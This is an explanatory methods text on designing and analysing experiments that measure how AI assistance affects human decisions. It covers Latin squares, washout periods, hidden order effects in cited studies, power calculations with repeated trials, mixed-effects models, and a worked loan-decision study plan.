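Rotating the same cases through every condition is safer than matching separate sets for difficulty, because a matched set can easily turn out harder, as the ContextBuddy study showed. In *Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent* (2026), 15 readers shared 45 cases in each clinical scenario. Each reader judged three cases without help and three with each of two AI systems. Every case appeared once in each condition, each time with a different reader, so no condition had easier cases.

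A study with three or more conditions can use a *Latin square*, a set of orders in which each condition appears once in every position. For three conditions, ABC, BCA and CAB form a Latin square. But B directly follows A twice and A never directly follows B, so what participants learn in A affects B more than what they learn in B affects A. Using all six possible orders fixes this. With four conditions, the orders ABDC, BCAD, CDBA and DACB are enough for each condition to directly follow every other exactly once. Even with these balanced orders, the results can be biased if carryover, the effect of one condition on later ones, differs between conditions.

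A Latin square balances only the factors included in it. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists judged 20 tissue images without AI and then, at least two weeks later, the same images with it. A ten-by-ten square balanced the order of the images within each set, but the round with AI always came second, so practice could still affect the comparison between the rounds.

*Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer*, a systematic review, found breaks between sessions (washout periods) of one week to six months, and four studies with no break. Fink, Römer and colleagues (2026), in *Radiologists’ memory as a data protection risk*, showed 33 radiologists new X-rays of patients they had seen a median of 35 hours earlier. The radiologists said they remembered 50% of these patients, but also 20% of patients they had never seen. If they guessed at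 the same rate about seen patients they didn't recognise, they truly recognised about 37%. A break of a day or two is therefore too short for radiologists to forget the cases, though the study doesn't show how long would be enough.

More participants drop out when the break between sessions is longer, and the break doesn't reset performance to its starting level. Baltay and colleagues had high-school students look for arthritis in 50 knee X-rays, once with a classifier's help and once without, 28 days apart. Of the 68 students who enrolled, 17 missed the second session. With a radiologist panel's readings as the standard, the odds of a correct answer were 24% lower in the second session (odds ratio 0.763, p = 0.008). After adjusting for this, the classifier raised the odds by about 19%, but this effect was not reliable. If every student had used the classifier in the second session, it would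 have appeared to lower the odds by about 10% (1.185 × 0.763 = 0.90).

The same study shows why researchers should decide in advance what counts as a right answer. The classifier raised accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3% when answers were scored against the X-rays' original labels. The panel considered 23 of the images too ambiguous to classify, and on the other 27, accuracy rose only from 78.4% to 80.8%.

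### What order checks can miss

Two studies show why it can be a mistake to conclude that order didn't matter because scores didn't differ significantly by position. Researchers often draw this conclusion.

In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 81 groups of three people played three bargaining games. An AI gave advice in one game, commented on people's own plans in another, and could act for them in the remaining one. The researchers used all six orders of these conditions, with 13 to 15 groups in each. Average gains from trade, as a share of the maximum possible, were 0.556 in the first game played, 0.557 in the second and 0.611 in the third. None of the pairwise differences was significant (p = 0.985, 0.068 and 0.096), and the researchers concluded in an appendix that counterbalancing had dealt with order effects.

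But the rise from the first to the third game was 0.055, with a 95% interval from about −0.01 to 0.12. The data are therefore compatible with an order effect larger than 0.084, the largest benefit of any kind of AI help in the study. Comparing the third game with the average of the first two would have been a more sensitive test. The published figures suggest a p-value of roughly 0.04 for that comparison, although it is easier to think of after seeing the results.

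Counterbalancing would mostly cancel an improvement shared by all three kinds of help. Zhu and colleagues raise a more serious possibility, that people who first watch the AI act for them learn bolder trades and use them in later games. To test this, researchers could take the groups that had AI advice in their second game and compare those that had just used the delegate with those that had just used the commenting AI. With about 13 groups on each side, the standard error is around 0.08, as large as the study's main effect. Zhu and colleagues say that 81 groups are too few to test such effects.

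The 0.084 comes from a comparison with people in an earlier study, who played without AI. The recruitment rules and payments were the same, but the participants or the website may have changed since. Recruiting the comparison group at the same time would have removed that doubt.

In *Towards Effective Human-in-the-Loop Assistive AI Agents*, Bellos, Li and colleagues (2025) studied people doing practical tasks such as making tea and applying a tourniquet. Each person repeated the same task without help, with paper instructions and with an AI guide in a headset. There were six orders of these conditions but only 12 people, so two people per order. Unaided attempts succeeded 20% of the time when they came first, 50% when people had started with paper instructions and 67% when they had started with the AI.

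The benefit of the AI depends heavily on the order of conditions. It was 50 points on first attempts (70% against 20%) and 30 points among people who had started with paper (80% against 50%). Bellos and colleagues were right to report the orders separately, but they also conclude that the AI teaches people better than the alternatives. The gap between 67% and 50% is weak evidence for that. Twelve people doing four tasks would give at most 16 attempts in each group, so the standard error of the gap is at least 17 points. The groups also can't have been equal in size, because a success rate of 28.57% on first attempts with paper is only possible if the number of attempts is a multiple of seven, and 70% with the AI requires a multiple of ten.

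### Why 40 decisions are not 40 independent observations

Decisions by the same person resemble one another because some people are better at the task. A study with 100 people making 40 decisions each therefore contains less information than one with 4,000 people making one each.

Suppose average accuracy is 70% and people's true accuracy has a standard deviation of 8 points. In squared percentage points, the variance of one person's score over 40 trials is:

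variation in skill + luck = 8² + (70 × 30 − 8²) / 40 = 64 + 51 = 115

Treating the trials as independent gives only 70 × 30 / 40 = 52.5. For an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference between two groups at the 5% level:

people per group = 2 × variance × 2.8² / 5²

This gives 73 people per group. Using the wrong variance gives 33, and a study that small would often miss the effect. Adding trials reduces the number of people needed, but even with unlimited trials the study would need 41 per group because people vary in skill.

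The study needs many cases as well as many participants, because context may help a lot on some cases and do harm on others. If its effect varies between cases with a standard deviation of 15 points, a set of 40 cases adds a standard error of 15 / √40 = 2.4 points, however many people take part. Detecting a 5-point effect with 80% probability requires a total standard error of at most 1.8 points, so 40 cases are too few. With 200 cases, the standard error they add falls to 1.1 points.

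Baltay and colleagues' analysis accounted for repeated decisions by the same student but not for variation between cases, which they left to future work. Their result is therefore better evidence of how other students would judge the same X-rays than of how students would judge new ones.

### A model for accuracy and time

A *mixed-effects model* estimates the effects of context and practice while allowing people and cases to differ. For accuracy, the model is:

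log odds of a right decision = b₀ + b₁ × context + b₂ × L + b₃ × context × L + person + case + (case response × context)

Context is 1 if the contextual information is on screen and 0 if it isn't. L is the base-2 logarithm of the trial number, so it is 0 on trial 1 and rises by 1 each time the trial number doubles. The "person" and "case" terms adjust the odds for how good each person is and how easy each case is. The "case response" term lets context help more on some cases than on others.

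The model for time has the same terms on the right, plus random error, and predicts the natural logarithm of seconds. These coefficients are invented:

| Term | Accuracy model | Time model |
|---|---|---|
| Starting level | 0.62: without context, 65% right on trial 1 | 3.00: without context, 20 seconds on trial 1 |
| Context | −0.20: on trial 1, context lowers the odds of a right decision by 18% | 0.30: on trial 1, context adds 35% to the time |
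| Log trial number | 0.05: without context, each doubling of trials raises the odds by 5% | −0.15: without context, each doubling cuts the time by 14% |
| Context × log trial number | 0.10: with context, each doubling raises the odds by a further 11% | −0.04: with context, each doubling cuts the time by a further 4% |

For a typical person and case, they predict:

| Trial | Accuracy without context | Accuracy with context | Seconds without context | Seconds with context |
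|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 60% | 20 | 27 |
| 4 | 67% | 67% | 15 | 19 |
| 32 | 70% | 76% | 9.5 | 10.5 |

The context coefficient describes only the first trial. Someone who reported it as the effect of context would conclude that a display which helps from the fifth trial onwards is harmful. It is clearer to report predicted accuracy at the stage of practice the study is about.

Davidson estimated a fixed baseline time for each person. That approach doesn't work when each person sees only one condition, because the baselines absorb the difference between the groups. The random person term avoids this by treating people as a sample from a wider population. Researchers should also let people learn at different rates, or the interaction will look more certain than it is. Checking the predictions against average scores in blocks of trials also helps, since a smooth curve fits sudden learning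 badly.

### A complete plan for a loan task

This plan tests whether showing a model's record on each kind of applicant improves loan decisions, using the accuracy figures from the earlier example.

1. The hypothesis is that people who always see the record will be more accurate on main trials 21 to 40 than people who never see it. The expected gain is 5 points, half of what an ideal participant could achieve. The researchers register this and the analysis before recruiting.
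2. They select 200 past loans with known outcomes, 100 to salaried and 100 to self-employed people. The model was right about 95 of the first 100 and 50 of the second. Applicants whom the lender rejected have no outcome, so the results apply only to the kind of people who got loans.
3. Everyone judges ten other loans with feedback but without the model or its record. They learn that people get about 70% right and the model 72.5%, then answer questions about the instructions. The researchers exclude people only at this stage.
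4. They recruit both groups over the same period and assign people at random in pairs. Both members of a pair judge the same 40 loans in the same order, one with the record and one without. Each set has 20 loans of each kind, with the model right on 19 and 10 of them, so the record shown on screen is true of the cases people see.
5. The model's recommendation is on screen from the start of each trial, as it would be at work. Participants get no feedback, since lenders usually wait months to learn whether someone repays.
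6. Everyone rates their trust in the model after trials 20 and 40. They then judge ten more loans without the record, which nobody knew would happen, and see their scores at the end. Each right decision earns the same bonus.
7. The researchers recruit 180 people per group. Over 20 trials, the variance of a person's score is 64 + 2,036 / 20 = 166. Allowing for variation between the 200 loans, the study needs 161 people per group, and the rest allow for a 10% loss.
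8. The main analysis fits the accuracy model and averages the predicted difference between the groups over trials 21 to 40. Before collecting data, the researchers run it on simulated participants to check that it recovers a known effect.
9. Secondary analyses cover the first five trials, the ten trials after removal, decision time, trust, and how often people follow right and wrong advice. The estimate for the first five trials will be accurate only to within about 5 points, so it can detect only a large effect of first use.

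The 95% interval for the main result should extend about 3.5 points on either side of the estimate. An interval from 2 to 9 points would support the hypothesis, and one from −4 to 3 would rule out the expected gain. The researchers should report an interval from −1 to 6 as inconclusive, not as evidence that the record doesn't help.
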